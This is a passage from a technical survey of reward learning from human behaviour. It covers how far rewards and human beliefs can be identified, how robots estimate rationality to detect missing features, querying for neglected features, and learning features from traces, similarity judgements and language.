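A learner that interprets the demonstrator correctly can still meet the same problem if someone uses the inferred reward in a new environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that, for any choice of expected rewards for the state-action pairs whose outcome probabilities differ between the two environments, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and produces those expected rewards in the new environment.

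These are worst cases, and they depend on rewards that few people would have. If the learner only considers rewards between −10 and 10, the rewards of the two outcomes in the example differ by at most 20, so the error of one percentage point changes the action's average reward by at most 0.2. Skalse and Abate report that most of their results still hold when they restrict the possible rewards or make assumptions about which ones the learner tends to choose, but they describe this work as preliminary. In the simulations in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the demonstrator's beliefs. Skalse and Abate object that these simulations measured error by the distance between lists of reward values, which can be small even when two rewards favour very different behaviour. The theorems show that a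 small error in T_H can do serious harm, but not how often it does.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

A learner has to make many assumptions because the reward and the demonstrator's believed dynamics contain more unknowns than behaviour alone can determine. Reddy and colleagues tested their method on a grid of 49 cells with four actions. The probabilities of the four actions in a cell sum to one, so a complete policy contains 49 × 3 = 147 independent numbers. A reward for every action in every cell contains 196 numbers, and a full table of believed dynamics contains 9,408 independent numbers.

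Suppose first that the learner knows T_H, and also knows the reward of one action a₀ in every state, for example that standing still is worth nothing. That leaves 147 unknown rewards, as many as the numbers in the policy. With β = 1 and the soft value, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and the learner can solve for V:

V(s) = R(s, a₀) − log π(a₀ | s) + γ Σ_s′ T_H(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′)

This gives one linear equation per state and has exactly one solution. The remaining rewards follow:

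R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ T_H(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Economists often identify rewards in this way. The method needs the correct noise distribution, discount factor, reward for a₀ and T_H. If the learner substitutes a different table of beliefs for T_H, it gets a different reward that fits the same policy perfectly. So even if every planner is Boltzmann-rational, each possible table of beliefs has a matching reward, and behaviour on one task cannot show which pair is right.

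Assuming that the demonstrator's beliefs are correct (T_H = T) removes all 9,408 unknown beliefs at once. The gain can be large, as in an example from Rawat and Rust. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little change in the tax, so past data could not show directly what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, and predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off. Nobody has observed that alternative, so the prediction relies on the model of how people plan. If buyers had misjudged future fuel costs, for example, a model that assumed correct beliefs would have wrongly attributed some of their choices to taste.

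A milder version allows only certain kinds of false belief. One example is the action-intent prior of Reddy and colleagues, which reduces the 9,408 unknowns to 588. However, the person's real mistake may not be among the kinds allowed. As with the notches, the answer also depends on the probability the learner assigned to each mistake beforehand.

**Observing tasks with known rewards.** Each task whose reward the learner knows adds 147 numbers and no new unknowns, provided the person's beliefs stay the same. On this count, determining a full table of beliefs would take at least 64 such tasks, but only four with the action-intent prior. These are minimums, since some tasks give overlapping information and real choices are noisy. Someone also has to be sure that the person is pursuing the assigned goal.

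Observing the person in a second environment with the same reward adds another 147 numbers, for a total of 294. That is more than the 196 unknown rewards, if the learner knows what the person believes in both environments. Earlier work gave a yes-or-no condition for when two environments differ enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) replaced it with a measure of how much they differ, based on the angles between spaces that the two sets of transition probabilities define. If the environments differ enough, a reward learned from two experts works under any dynamics. The paper also gives a condition under which a reward learned from a single expert survives small changes in the dynamics. Both guarantees are for experts who share one reward.

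If the learner doesn't know the person's beliefs, each new environment may add 9,408 unknowns along with its 147 numbers. Variation can still help if the learner is considering only a few explanations. If the council moves the stairs to the far end of the shortcut, a person who plans two steps ahead will see a cost of 2 either way and take the shortcut on half of all days. The other three explanations predict no change. Pointing out the shortcut without mentioning its safety should change a person's behaviour only if they had not noticed it. Telling someone who knows the shortcut that nobody has ever fallen there should affect them if they think it dangerous, but not if they simply dislike it. As with the two towns and their floods, these tests work only if the learner assumes that the reward stays the same.

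The learner could measure the person's beliefs directly by asking how likely a fall is. An answer of 10% supports the second explanation, and an answer of zero supports one of the others. This needs no new environment, but the answer may not describe the belief that guides the behaviour. In the pendulum experiments, most people who caught the ball well drew the wrong path. Asking can also change the person's beliefs, because someone who had never noticed the shortcut learns of it from the question.

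Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider a case where beliefs are especially hard to measure. People evaluating an AI system may not fully understand its behaviour, so they rate what they think it did. Lang and Forré propose modelling these beliefs and using them to interpret the ratings, and they analyse when this still leaves the evaluator's values ambiguous.

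Ambiguity about the reward can remain even when the learner has a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs. Suppose an evaluator gives a coding assistant 5 points for working code and would take away 20 if it deleted the user's files. If the evaluator never suspects a deletion, no rating reflects the 20-point penalty, so the learner can't recover it. If the evaluator sometimes suspects one, the ratings do contain this information. False suspicions are as useful as true ones, as long as the learner knows about them. Because an exact model of someone's beliefs is hard to obtain, Lang and Forré also define a weaker requirement, called belief model covering. They tentatively suggest meeting it with the internal representations of large pretrained models, adapted to mimic evaluators.

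### Learning from people whose rewards are known

A learner can also learn from examples how behaviour relates to reward, without specifying the planner in advance. In the first of two algorithms in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network, structured like a planner, to predict a policy from a reward, using demonstrators whose rewards they knew. For a new demonstrator, they held the network fixed and searched for the reward that made it produce the observed policy. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) note in *Supervised Reward Inference* that nobody has extended this algorithm beyond tasks with a small, listed set of states.

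The second algorithm of Shah and colleagues does not need known rewards. It starts with a planner that is close to noisily rational, then adjusts the planner and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it, so its answer depends on the starting point. Armstrong and Mindermann still called an early version of this work promising, because a mild assumption of near-rationality may be the kind of normative assumption a learner needs.

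Schwarzer and colleagues leave out the planner altogether. Their method, supervised reward inference, trains one network to summarise a set of trajectories τ and another to predict the reward of any state s from that summary. With f for the first network and g for the second, training minimises the average of

(g(s, f(τ)) − R(s))²

over many people or tasks for which R is known. The labelled states need not be ones that the demonstrators visited. The behaviour need not be an attempt to earn the reward either, so a gesture towards a cup can serve as well as a clumsy attempt to lift it.

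The method scored close to the maximum on the benchmark from Shah and colleagues. Schwarzer and colleagues also tested it on simulated robot-arm tasks, such as reaching a point or picking up and placing an object. They report that it inferred rewards as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when the demonstrations were very poor. The pick-and-place task needed an exceptionally accurate reward, and it was where the method most needed plenty of data.

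They also prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, the method is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other use of the same behaviour would do better on average. It can still be wrong about individuals. Suppose that 70% of the demonstrators in the training data who avoid the shortcut dislike it, with an extra penalty of 6, while the other 30% only think it dangerous and have no extra penalty. Both groups behave the same way, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average penalty, 4.2. This exceeds the 3 units that the shortcut saves, so the system takes all of them along the main road, including the 30% who would be better off with the shortcut.

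The guarantee also holds only if later users resemble the people in the training data. Suppose the system then guides people visiting the town. Only 20% of them dislike the shortcut, and the rest wrongly think it is dangerous. The correct average is now 1.2, so the shortcut is the better choice for the group. The system still predicts 4.2 because the visitors behave like the people it learned from. There is a similar risk in collecting labels from experiments where researchers assign the goals, since people may plan more carefully in a test than on their way home.

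## Detecting that the learner's features do not explain the person

The methods above choose among explanations already available to the learner. If all of these are wrong, the learner still returns the one that fits best. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way for a robot to detect this. Most learners fix the rationality coefficient β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it from what the person does. They treat a low value as a sign that the robot's features are inadequate, not that the person is erratic, and call the estimate the robot's situational confidence.

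In earlier work on predicting where pedestrians will walk, a robot relied less on its predictions when people moved in ways that had low probability under its model. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu et al., 2018) first applied this idea to reward learning. In its example, a person pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but the push also changes its distance from the table. If the robot treats every push as evidence about the features it has, it wrongly learns to move closer to the table.

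### Estimating β from a demonstration

The robot scores a trajectory ζ by a weighted sum of its features, w · φ(ζ), and applies the Boltzmann-rational model to whole trajectories:

P(ζ | w, β) = exp(β w · φ(ζ)) / Σ_ζ′ exp(β w · φ(ζ′))

It then updates a joint belief about the weights and β:

b_new(w, β) ∝ P(ζ | w, β) · b_old(w, β)

The weights always have length 1, which gives β a fixed scale.

Suppose the robot has two features, clearance from a laptop and closeness to the table, and only three routes are possible. Route A scores 1 on laptop clearance and 0 on table closeness, and route B scores 0 and 1. Route C scores 0 on both, but it keeps the cup away from the person, which the robot does not measure. The accompanying table gives the probability of the route the person took under different rewards and values of β.

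| Route taken | Feature that matters in the assumed reward | β = 0.01 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Laptop | 0.34 | 0.58 | Over 0.99 |
| A | Table | 0.33 | 0.21 | Under 0.001 |
| C | Laptop | 0.33 | 0.21 | Under 0.001 |
| C | Table | 0.33 | 0.21 | Under 0.001 |

If the person takes route A, the laptop reward with a high β fits best. If the person takes route C, both rewards fit best at the lowest β, and they fit equally well. The robot can warn that its features may not explain the person when the most probable β is below a threshold for every possible set of weights. Because typical β values vary by task, Bobu and colleagues suggest using a few simulated trajectories to set the threshold.

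The same calculation limits how much the robot learns. When β is close to zero, every set of weights gives the demonstration nearly the same probability, so the robot's belief about the weights barely changes.

To test this, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and it used 1,500 computed trajectories to approximate the full set of motions the person could have demonstrated.

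When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the correct weights with a high β. The robot's belief peaked at β = 100 for one good demonstration, but at about 1 for all 12 together, because two people had come too close to the laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its belief spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

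β can also be low when the robot has the relevant feature, as happened with a third instruction, to keep the cup close to the table. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table over the trajectory, so its ideal demonstration lowered the cup immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, which looked like poor execution. The robot could not clearly identify the right weights from a single demonstration, but it could from all 12.

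Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish missing features from a wrong model of how people choose. The driver who does not represent ice would also produce a low β, even if the learner has a feature for ice, because the learner is wrong about the driver's beliefs. A low β is therefore better evidence that something in the learner's model is wrong than that a feature is missing.

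### Estimating β from a push

A robot that people correct while it moves has to interpret each push almost at once, which leaves no time to compute the full joint belief. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β from how efficiently the person pushed. The robot bends its planned trajectory in the direction of the push u and computes the features of the result. It then finds u*, the smallest push that would have produced the same features. The estimate is

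β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight the person puts on effort.

Suppose the robot's only feature is the height of the cup. If someone pushes almost straight down with a force of 5, a push of 4.9 might have lowered the cup just as much, so the difference in the brackets is about 1. If someone pushes mostly sideways with the same force, a push of 1 might have been enough, so the difference is 24 and β̂ is about 24 times lower. The person has apparently wasted most of their effort, which suggests they were trying to change something other than height.

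The robot turns β̂ into a probability p that its features explain the push, taking into account how much the push changed those features. It then updates the weights:

w_new = w_old + α · p · [φ(ζ_D) − φ(ζ_R)]

Here ζ_R is the planned trajectory, ζ_D is the bent one, and α sets the size of a full update. Earlier methods in effect set p to 1. With p = 0.1 the weights move a tenth as far, and with p = 0 they do not change.

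To calibrate p, the researchers told another 12 people what to correct and recorded their pushes, so they knew which pushes the robot's features could explain. The estimates of β were significantly higher for those pushes (p-value 0.0017). The other pushes still noticeably changed the values of the robot's features, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach.

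A further 12 people corrected the robot while it learned. In two tasks it carried a cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each error, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers compared the new method with one that used a fixed β:

| Measure | Relevant feature missing | Relevant feature present |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the final and desired trajectories | Smaller with estimated β (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
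| Total movement of the weights during learning | Less with estimated β (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because smaller updates keep the robot from learning the wrong thing without teaching it what the person meant. If it ignores a push that moved it away from someone's face, it will come just as close next time. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person could instead stop and ask for clarification.

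The test favoured the method in one respect, because it used the same kinds of correction as the calibration pushes. A robot in someone's home would receive corrections for which nobody had collected labelled examples.

*Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu, 2023) presents a low β as a way to detect a mismatch between the person's representation and the robot's. It also extends the method to teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot and the robot assists.

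### A wrong feature that fits

In the example with three routes, the robot detected its missing feature only because route C scored badly on the features it had. Suppose instead that the laptop is next to the person, so the route furthest from the person is also the furthest from the laptop. The person takes this route to protect their clothes, but the robot infers that they are avoiding the laptop. The fit is excellent and β is high, so the robot does not detect the missing feature. The flooded road example has the same problem, because a bonus for the long road could explain the commuter's choices exactly.

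Bobu and colleagues found this when they changed the person's starting position and again asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies. Some of the 12 demonstrations also stayed well away from the laptop, and one of these gave high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Others took a short path that avoided the person but not the laptop, and one of these gave low confidence in every set of weights.

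Combining demonstrations of both kinds lowers β but may not show that the robot's features fail to explain people's choices. If half the people in the example take route A and half take route C, the laptop reward fits best with β = 0.69, at which it predicts route A half the time. People who all want to avoid the laptop but often fail could make the same choices. The robot would learn more from a new layout where the laptop and the person are far apart, because the two explanations then predict different routes.

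Adding features makes this blind spot larger. Each new feature may happen to correlate with what the person cares about, and a large neural network can fit a reward to almost any single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem and expect robots with more expressive models to need more data, and more varied data, to rule out wrong explanations. A robot with very few features will often notice that it can't explain a person's behavior, but a more capable robot may be confident in a wrong explanation.

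### A separate β for each feature

A person can also know that something matters but fail to show it. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and move past a laptop at varying distances, even though they want the robot to stay away from the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this case with Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, in which the robot finds features that the demonstrations may have neglected, then asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

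Their model gives each feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(ζ | w, β) ∝ exp(Σ_i β_i w_i φ_i(ζ))

A high β_i means that the demonstrator reliably acts on feature i, and β_i = 0 means that the feature has no effect on the demonstration. Unlike a single β, these separate values can represent a person who is careful about the angle of the cup but careless about the laptop in the same movement.

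The weight w_i and the coefficient β_i appear only as a product. If the laptop matters to someone (w_i = 0.8) but they ignore it (β_i = 0), the product is 0. If someone else attends fully to the laptop (say, β_i = 5) but doesn't mind where the cup goes (w_i = 0), the product is also 0. Both people produce the same distribution of demonstrations, so the robot cannot tell which person it is watching, however many demonstrations it sees.

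Asking can separate the two because it changes β_i but should not change w_i. Suppose the robot says it is uncertain about the laptop, and this raises the person's β_i to 5. The product β_i w_i becomes 4 for the person who cares and stays at 0 for the one who doesn't. If two otherwise equal routes differ by 0.5 in laptop clearance, the first person takes the safer route 88% of the time and the second takes it 50% of the time.

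This works only if the question does not itself create a preference. Someone with no view about the laptop may avoid it after the robot mentions it, because they assume the robot should avoid it. The robot would then infer a preference that the person did not have before the question.

### Finding the neglected features

Merker and colleagues decide what to ask about by looking at how much each feature varies between demonstrations. The cup's angle should be similar every time if the person controls it carefully, while the distance to the laptop should vary more if they neglect it.

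A feature's variance is hard to interpret without a baseline, because distances vary more than angles whether or not the demonstrator attends to them. The researchers therefore simulate one demonstrator for each possible combination of attended features. They repeatedly draw ten demonstrations from each simulated demonstrator and record the variance of every feature. This gives two reference distributions per feature, one for demonstrators who attend to it and one for those who do not.

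The robot then compares every possible set of neglected features:

P(neglected set | variances) ∝ P(neglected set) × Π_i P(variance of feature i | attended or neglected)

Suppose the observed variance of laptop distance is six times as likely if the person neglected the laptop, and the observed variance of cup angle is ten times as likely if they attended to the angle. If all sets of neglected features were equally probable beforehand, the probability that the person neglected only the laptop is 6/7 × 10/11, or 78%.

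Irrelevant features also vary freely, and a robot that asked about one, such as the distance to an apple, would waste the person's time. Merker and colleagues use a large language model, GPT-5.2, to remove features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task. This also reduces computation, because the number of possible sets of neglected features doubles with each added feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight.

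Low variance does not always indicate attention. A person who takes the same straight path every time will pass the laptop at the same distance without thinking about it. A person who falsely believes that the laptop is waterproof may do the same. The test could classify both as careful demonstrators. It also treats the variances of different features as independent once their status is known, although Merker and colleagues note that features are often correlated.

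After choosing a feature, the robot names it in a fixed sentence and asks the person to demonstrate the task again while focusing on that feature. For the original demonstrations, the learner assigns a low coefficient β_i to the neglected features and a high one to the rest. It does the reverse for the new demonstrations. Otherwise, if the person tilted the cup while concentrating on the laptop, the learner would infer that spilling coffee was acceptable.

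### What happened when the robot asked

Merker and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated arm with four relevant features. Simulated demonstrators gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more that focused on whatever the robot asked about. The researchers measured the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest.

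With one neglected feature, the method did better than asking about random features in all four cases, and nearly as well as a version that was told which feature was neglected. The advantage was small for distance from the table, because the simulated people often demonstrated this feature well even when they neglected it. With two neglected features, the advantage varied with the pair. The method still did well after the researchers added four irrelevant objects. However, the simulated people followed the formula the learner assumed and always attended to the requested feature.

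Twelve people then took part in a study with a real Franka arm carrying a mug. The researchers told them that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Each participant gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, distance from a person and distance from a laptop, under three conditions. In the first, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In the second, it first showed the movement it had learned. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. The table shows how the new demonstrations changed the reward the robot achieved, as a share of the range of possible rewards.

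| What the robot did before asking | Separate coefficients for the new demonstrations | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | −0.018 |
| Showed its movement | No | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | No | −0.017 |
| Named the feature | Yes | +0.021 |

The result in the last row is significantly better than those in the first two (p < 0.001). But in the third row, where the learner treated all demonstrations alike, naming the feature did not help. When the learner applied separate coefficients in every condition, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from how the learner interpreted the answers. The question still contributed, because it gave the learner a reason to believe people were attending to the laptop rather than something else.

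When the feature was named, participants mostly reported emphasising it, whereas after watching the robot move they often misidentified the problem. The demonstrations themselves were less clear than these reports. Some people took uncertainty about "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and others as a request to stay as far away as possible. As a result, the averages for the named feature barely changed, but the differences between people grew. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce people's workload, and only five of the 12 participants preferred it.

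In the study, the robot always named the correct feature, so the results don't show how well the variance test works on human demonstrations. The researchers had also told all participants that the person and the laptop mattered, so no one could reveal indifference to them. The study therefore leaves open whether a question can distinguish neglect from indifference, the problem that motivated the method.

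### Asking for a choice instead of a demonstration

People who struggled to demonstrate a feature once may struggle again. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) therefore have the robot ask the person which of two trajectories is better, and use the same diagnosis to choose the pairs. Before the first question, the robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and sets the weights of irrelevant ones close to zero. The most informative questions then concern the neglected features, because the robot is most uncertain about them.

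In simulations, this starting point improved the reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with a robot that started from everything it had inferred. When the diagnosis was wrong, the robot sometimes discarded something it had learned correctly and needed several answers to recover it.

In a study with 12 people, both the new starting point and a sentence naming the neglected feature improved the reward after ten questions (p < 0.001 for each), and each helped more when combined with the other. The sentence also made the questions easier to answer. The researchers again gave the robot the correct diagnosis.

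Narrowing people's attention to one feature loses information about how they weigh it against others. If someone compares two trajectories only by their distance from the laptop, for example, the answer does not show how much spilled coffee they would accept for a greater distance. In simulations with one neglected feature, the learned reward improved over the first few explained questions and then got worse. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot becomes more certain, but have not tested this.

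### Which gaps each check can find

Situational confidence and Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying miss different problems. Suppose a person attends carefully to the cup's angle and height but neglects the laptop. A robot with a single β can explain this behavior perfectly by giving the laptop a weight of zero, so β is high and the robot detects no problem. The variance test in Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying can detect that the distance to the laptop varies, and the robot can then ask about it.

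Suppose the person is keeping the cup away from their body, and the robot has no feature for that. The variance test can only select features on the robot's list. If avoiding the person makes the laptop's distance vary, the robot may ask about the laptop, and the new demonstrations will not help it identify the missing feature. A single β can fall in this case, provided no listed feature varies with distance from the person, but a low β does not show which feature is missing.

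A robot could use β to decide whether its list includes enough features and the variance test to decide whether the demonstrations cover those features. None of these studies tested the two together, and a robot that used both would still fail to detect a missing feature that is closely correlated with a listed one.

### When people choose to intervene

The timing of corrections is also informative, but the estimate β̂ does not use it. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm as it placed shapes into matching holes. They trained a neural network to predict when someone would first intervene, using seven measures of the robot's motion, including how directly it moved towards the goal and how easily an observer could tell where it was going.

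This network predicted interventions better than one that used only path efficiency, the usual basis for a Boltzmann-rational model of corrections. A push at a time that an efficiency model does not predict may therefore be a reasonable response to motion that looks wrong or unclear. The comparison does not rule out Boltzmann models in general, because one whose reward included the other measures might also have predicted the timing.

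Combining timing with the position and direction of the person's first movement also helped Wang and colleagues infer more accurately where the person wanted the shape to go, except when they included corrections from the last tenth of the robot's path. Timing added nothing once the person had released the arm, because people usually let go very close to the goal.

The study did not test whether the timing of people's interventions can reveal a missing feature. The timing might reveal one if, for example, people intervened whenever the arm came near someone's face, regardless of the arm's height above the table. To detect this pattern, the robot would still need a record of where people's faces were.

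## Learning the person's features before learning the reward

A robot that detects a missing feature still has to learn it from a person. Learning it from more demonstrations is slow because each one shows the combined effect of everything the person cares about. Several research groups instead ask people for input that teaches only the features. The robot then learns the reward from a few demonstrations or comparisons.

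### The representation-alignment objective

In the survey that defines φ_H and φ_R, Bobu and colleagues state the goal as an optimisation problem. The robot should use the representation φ_R with the highest alignment score:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀ φ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ dim(Φ_R)

Here o_R and o_H are what the robot and the person observe as the world passes through the same sequence of states s. F is a matrix that translates the robot's features into the person's, dim(Φ_R) is the number of features the robot uses, and λ is the penalty per feature.

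The two terms correspond to the requirements that a representation capture everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. Bobu and colleagues add that the representation should take little human effort to learn, which is why F has to be linear. A robot that holds the right information in a tangled form would need many labelled examples to extract it. People should also be able to understand the representation, but the formula has no term for this because a robot that can translate its features into the person's can also show the person examples labelled with the translation.

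Suppose a person judges how a robot carries coffee by the cup's distance from a laptop in centimetres and its tilt in degrees. With λ = 0.1 and error values invented for illustration, four robots might score as follows.

| Robot's features | Squared error | Number of features | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop distance in inches, tilt in radians | 0 | 2 | −0.2 |
| Both, plus ten irrelevant features | 0 | 12 | −1.2 |
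| Raw positions of cup and laptop, rotation of cup | 3 | 15 | −4.5 |
| Laptop distance only | 5 | 1 | −5.1 |

The third robot has all the information it needs, but no linear combination of coordinates gives a distance.

Nobody can compute this score for a real person, because it requires the value of φ_H in every situation. Bobu and colleagues offer it as a standard for comparing methods. Unlike the teaching risk of Haug and colleagues, it counts errors in all the person's features equally, even features that hardly affect the reward.

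### Feature traces

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced a way to teach a robot one feature at a time. The person moves the robot from a state where the feature has a high value to one where it has a low value, without letting the value rise on the way. To teach the robot about being above a laptop, for example, the person holds the robot's arm directly over the laptop and then moves it sideways until the distance feels comfortable. The recorded sequence of states is called a feature trace.

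In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) extended the method to robots that start with no features. They chose traces over numerical ratings because people are unreliable at assigning precise feature values, and a robot would need many ratings. A trace takes a few seconds and provides many comparisons, since every earlier state should have at least as high a feature value as every later one. A trace of 21 states gives 210 ordered pairs.

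A neural network φ learns the feature from these pairs. It treats the probability that state s has a higher value than state s′ as

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

and training raises this probability for each pair in the recorded order. The method also assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. For each pair of starting states, and each pair of end states, training pushes the probability towards one half. Ten traces of 21 states therefore give 2,100 ordered pairs and 90 equal ones. If a trace has to start or end partway, the person can say so with a percentage.

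The order of the states shows that the feature falls but not how quickly. Someone may care a lot about the first ten centimetres from the laptop and very little about the next thirty, yet move the arm smoothly through both. The shape of the learned feature then depends on the network and on how the recorded states are spaced, and that shape affects any reward built on the feature.

The robot can ask for traces when its situational confidence in a correction is low. It adds the feature it learns from them with a weight of zero, then uses the original correction to update the weights. This assumes that the person knows which aspect of the movement they were correcting, which is reasonable for someone who has just pushed the arm. The person has more to do when the robot has no features, because they must think of every relevant feature and teach each one before giving demonstrations.

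In tests on a real robot arm with seven joints, the learned features closely resembled the true ones. When the robot already had some of the features and learned a missing one, the resulting reward generalised better than one that a neural network learned directly from raw states. Because of the pandemic, the researchers ran their user study online with a simulated arm. Non-experts taught useful features, but the advantage was less clear when the robot had to build its whole reward on features they had taught. According to the later survey, rewards built on taught features had about a third of the alignment error of rewards learned from raw observations, but the errors were about equal when the features were noisy.

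### Similarity judgements

People can't always break down what matters to them into features they could teach separately. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore show the person three trajectories and ask which two are most similar, without mentioning features. Someone who cares only about keeping the cup low and far from the laptop should pair two movements that both do this, even if they otherwise look quite different.

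A network maps each trajectory ξ to a point φ(ξ), and d is the squared distance between two points. If the person pairs trajectories P₁ and P₂ and leaves out N, training reduces

max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0)

where α is a margin. Suppose α = 1, the paired trajectories are 4 apart, and N is 3 from the first and 6 from the second. The first term is 2 and the second is 0, so training moves N away from the first trajectory or brings the pair closer together. Once the network has learned φ, the robot can reuse it to learn different people's rewards from their choices between trajectories.

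Bobu and colleagues simulated a small grid task and a robot-arm task, each with four true features. Each arm trajectory consisted of 2,037 numbers. After 1,000 answers to similarity questions, the learned representation predicted the true features better than its competitors and led to more accurate rewards. The competitors included a network trained to compress and reconstruct trajectories, and networks trained on the same number of answers to preference questions. With only 100 answers in the arm task, however, the method did no better than an untrained network with random weights. The networks trained on preferences often did worse than the random one, so learning the wrong features can give worse results than leaving the network untrained.

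In a user study, ten people each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions about the arm, with height above the table and distance from the laptop as the only features. The representation trained on all their similarity answers was twice as predictive of the two features as a random network. It also predicted people's preferences more accurately (p = 0.025), as did a representation trained without the similarity answers of the person whose preferences it predicted (p = 0.043). The second result suggests that many people could share the work of answering hundreds of questions.

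The improvement was much smaller than in simulation, and the study compared the method only with the random network. The researchers also described both features to participants before asking any questions, and they acknowledge that they "almost 'engineered' their internal representation". The study shows that people can convey features they have just heard about. It did not test whether similarity questions can find features that people cannot name, which was the reason for asking them.

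Similarity also depends on how much each feature matters to the person. Suppose trajectories 1 and 2 are at the same height but differ by 30 cm in laptop distance, while 1 and 3 are equally far from the laptop but differ by 30 cm in height. Someone worried about the laptop will pair 1 with 3, and someone worried about dropping the cup will pair 1 with 2. Some participants said they struggled with this kind of choice. The answers therefore reflect some of the preference that the method was supposed to learn later.

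Similarity questions might also reveal distinctions that a person does not make. A driver who doesn't notice ice should see no difference between an icy route and a dry one, and the learner could learn this without knowing the driver's reward. But a driver who sees the ice and considers it unimportant might give the same answer.

### Preferences over images and irrelevant details

A robot that sees through a camera has to find the person's features among thousands of pixels. Designers often start with a network already trained on images and adjust it with a side task, such as predicting how the scene will change. *What Matters to You?* (2023) argues that these side tasks contain no information from the person about what matters. Its method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning, trains the visual features on people's preferences between behaviours and combines this with optimal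 transport, which measures how far one collection of points would have to move to match another. In simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, the resulting rewards produced the preferred behaviour from little feedback, even when the features came from watching a robot with a different body.

*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) takes the same approach. It notes that feature traces and similarity questions had worked only with simple descriptions of the state, such as positions. Earlier work on images needed a reward value for every image, but the reward is what the robot is trying to learn.

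Preferences are easier to collect than traces, but they reveal only the features that decide them. If a person compares videos in which the laptop is always closed and out of reach, nothing in their answers trains a network to keep the laptop's position. Losing the position causes no errors until someone opens the laptop on the table. This may be why networks trained on preferences did so badly in the SIRL simulations, where the test rewards weighted the features differently from the training rewards.

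Users can also tell the robot what does not matter. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023), Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues generate counterfactual demonstrations, which show what the robot would have done if some detail of the scene had been different. A user who sees the robot fail with a red mug and succeed with a blue one can say that the colour is irrelevant. The system then trains on copies of its training data with mugs of many colours. In user experiments, this reduced the number of new demonstrations the robot needed. The method removes distinctions that the robot makes and the person doesn't, but it cannot add distinctions the robot lacks, because the system can vary only details it already represents.

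### Features from language

An instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" names a relevant feature and implies that others may be irrelevant. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4o, to infer which features are relevant. In the paper's task, a robot arm hands over a mug, and 19 numbers describe the arm, the table, the laptop and the person. For each instruction ℓ, GPT-4o returns a mask m, in which m_j is 1 if the j-th number is relevant and 0 otherwise.

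The robot could simply delete the numbers marked 0, but then a mistake in the mask would remove relevant information for good. Hwang and colleagues instead add a penalty to the usual IRL loss:

L = L_IRL + λ Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) |r(s^(j) | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

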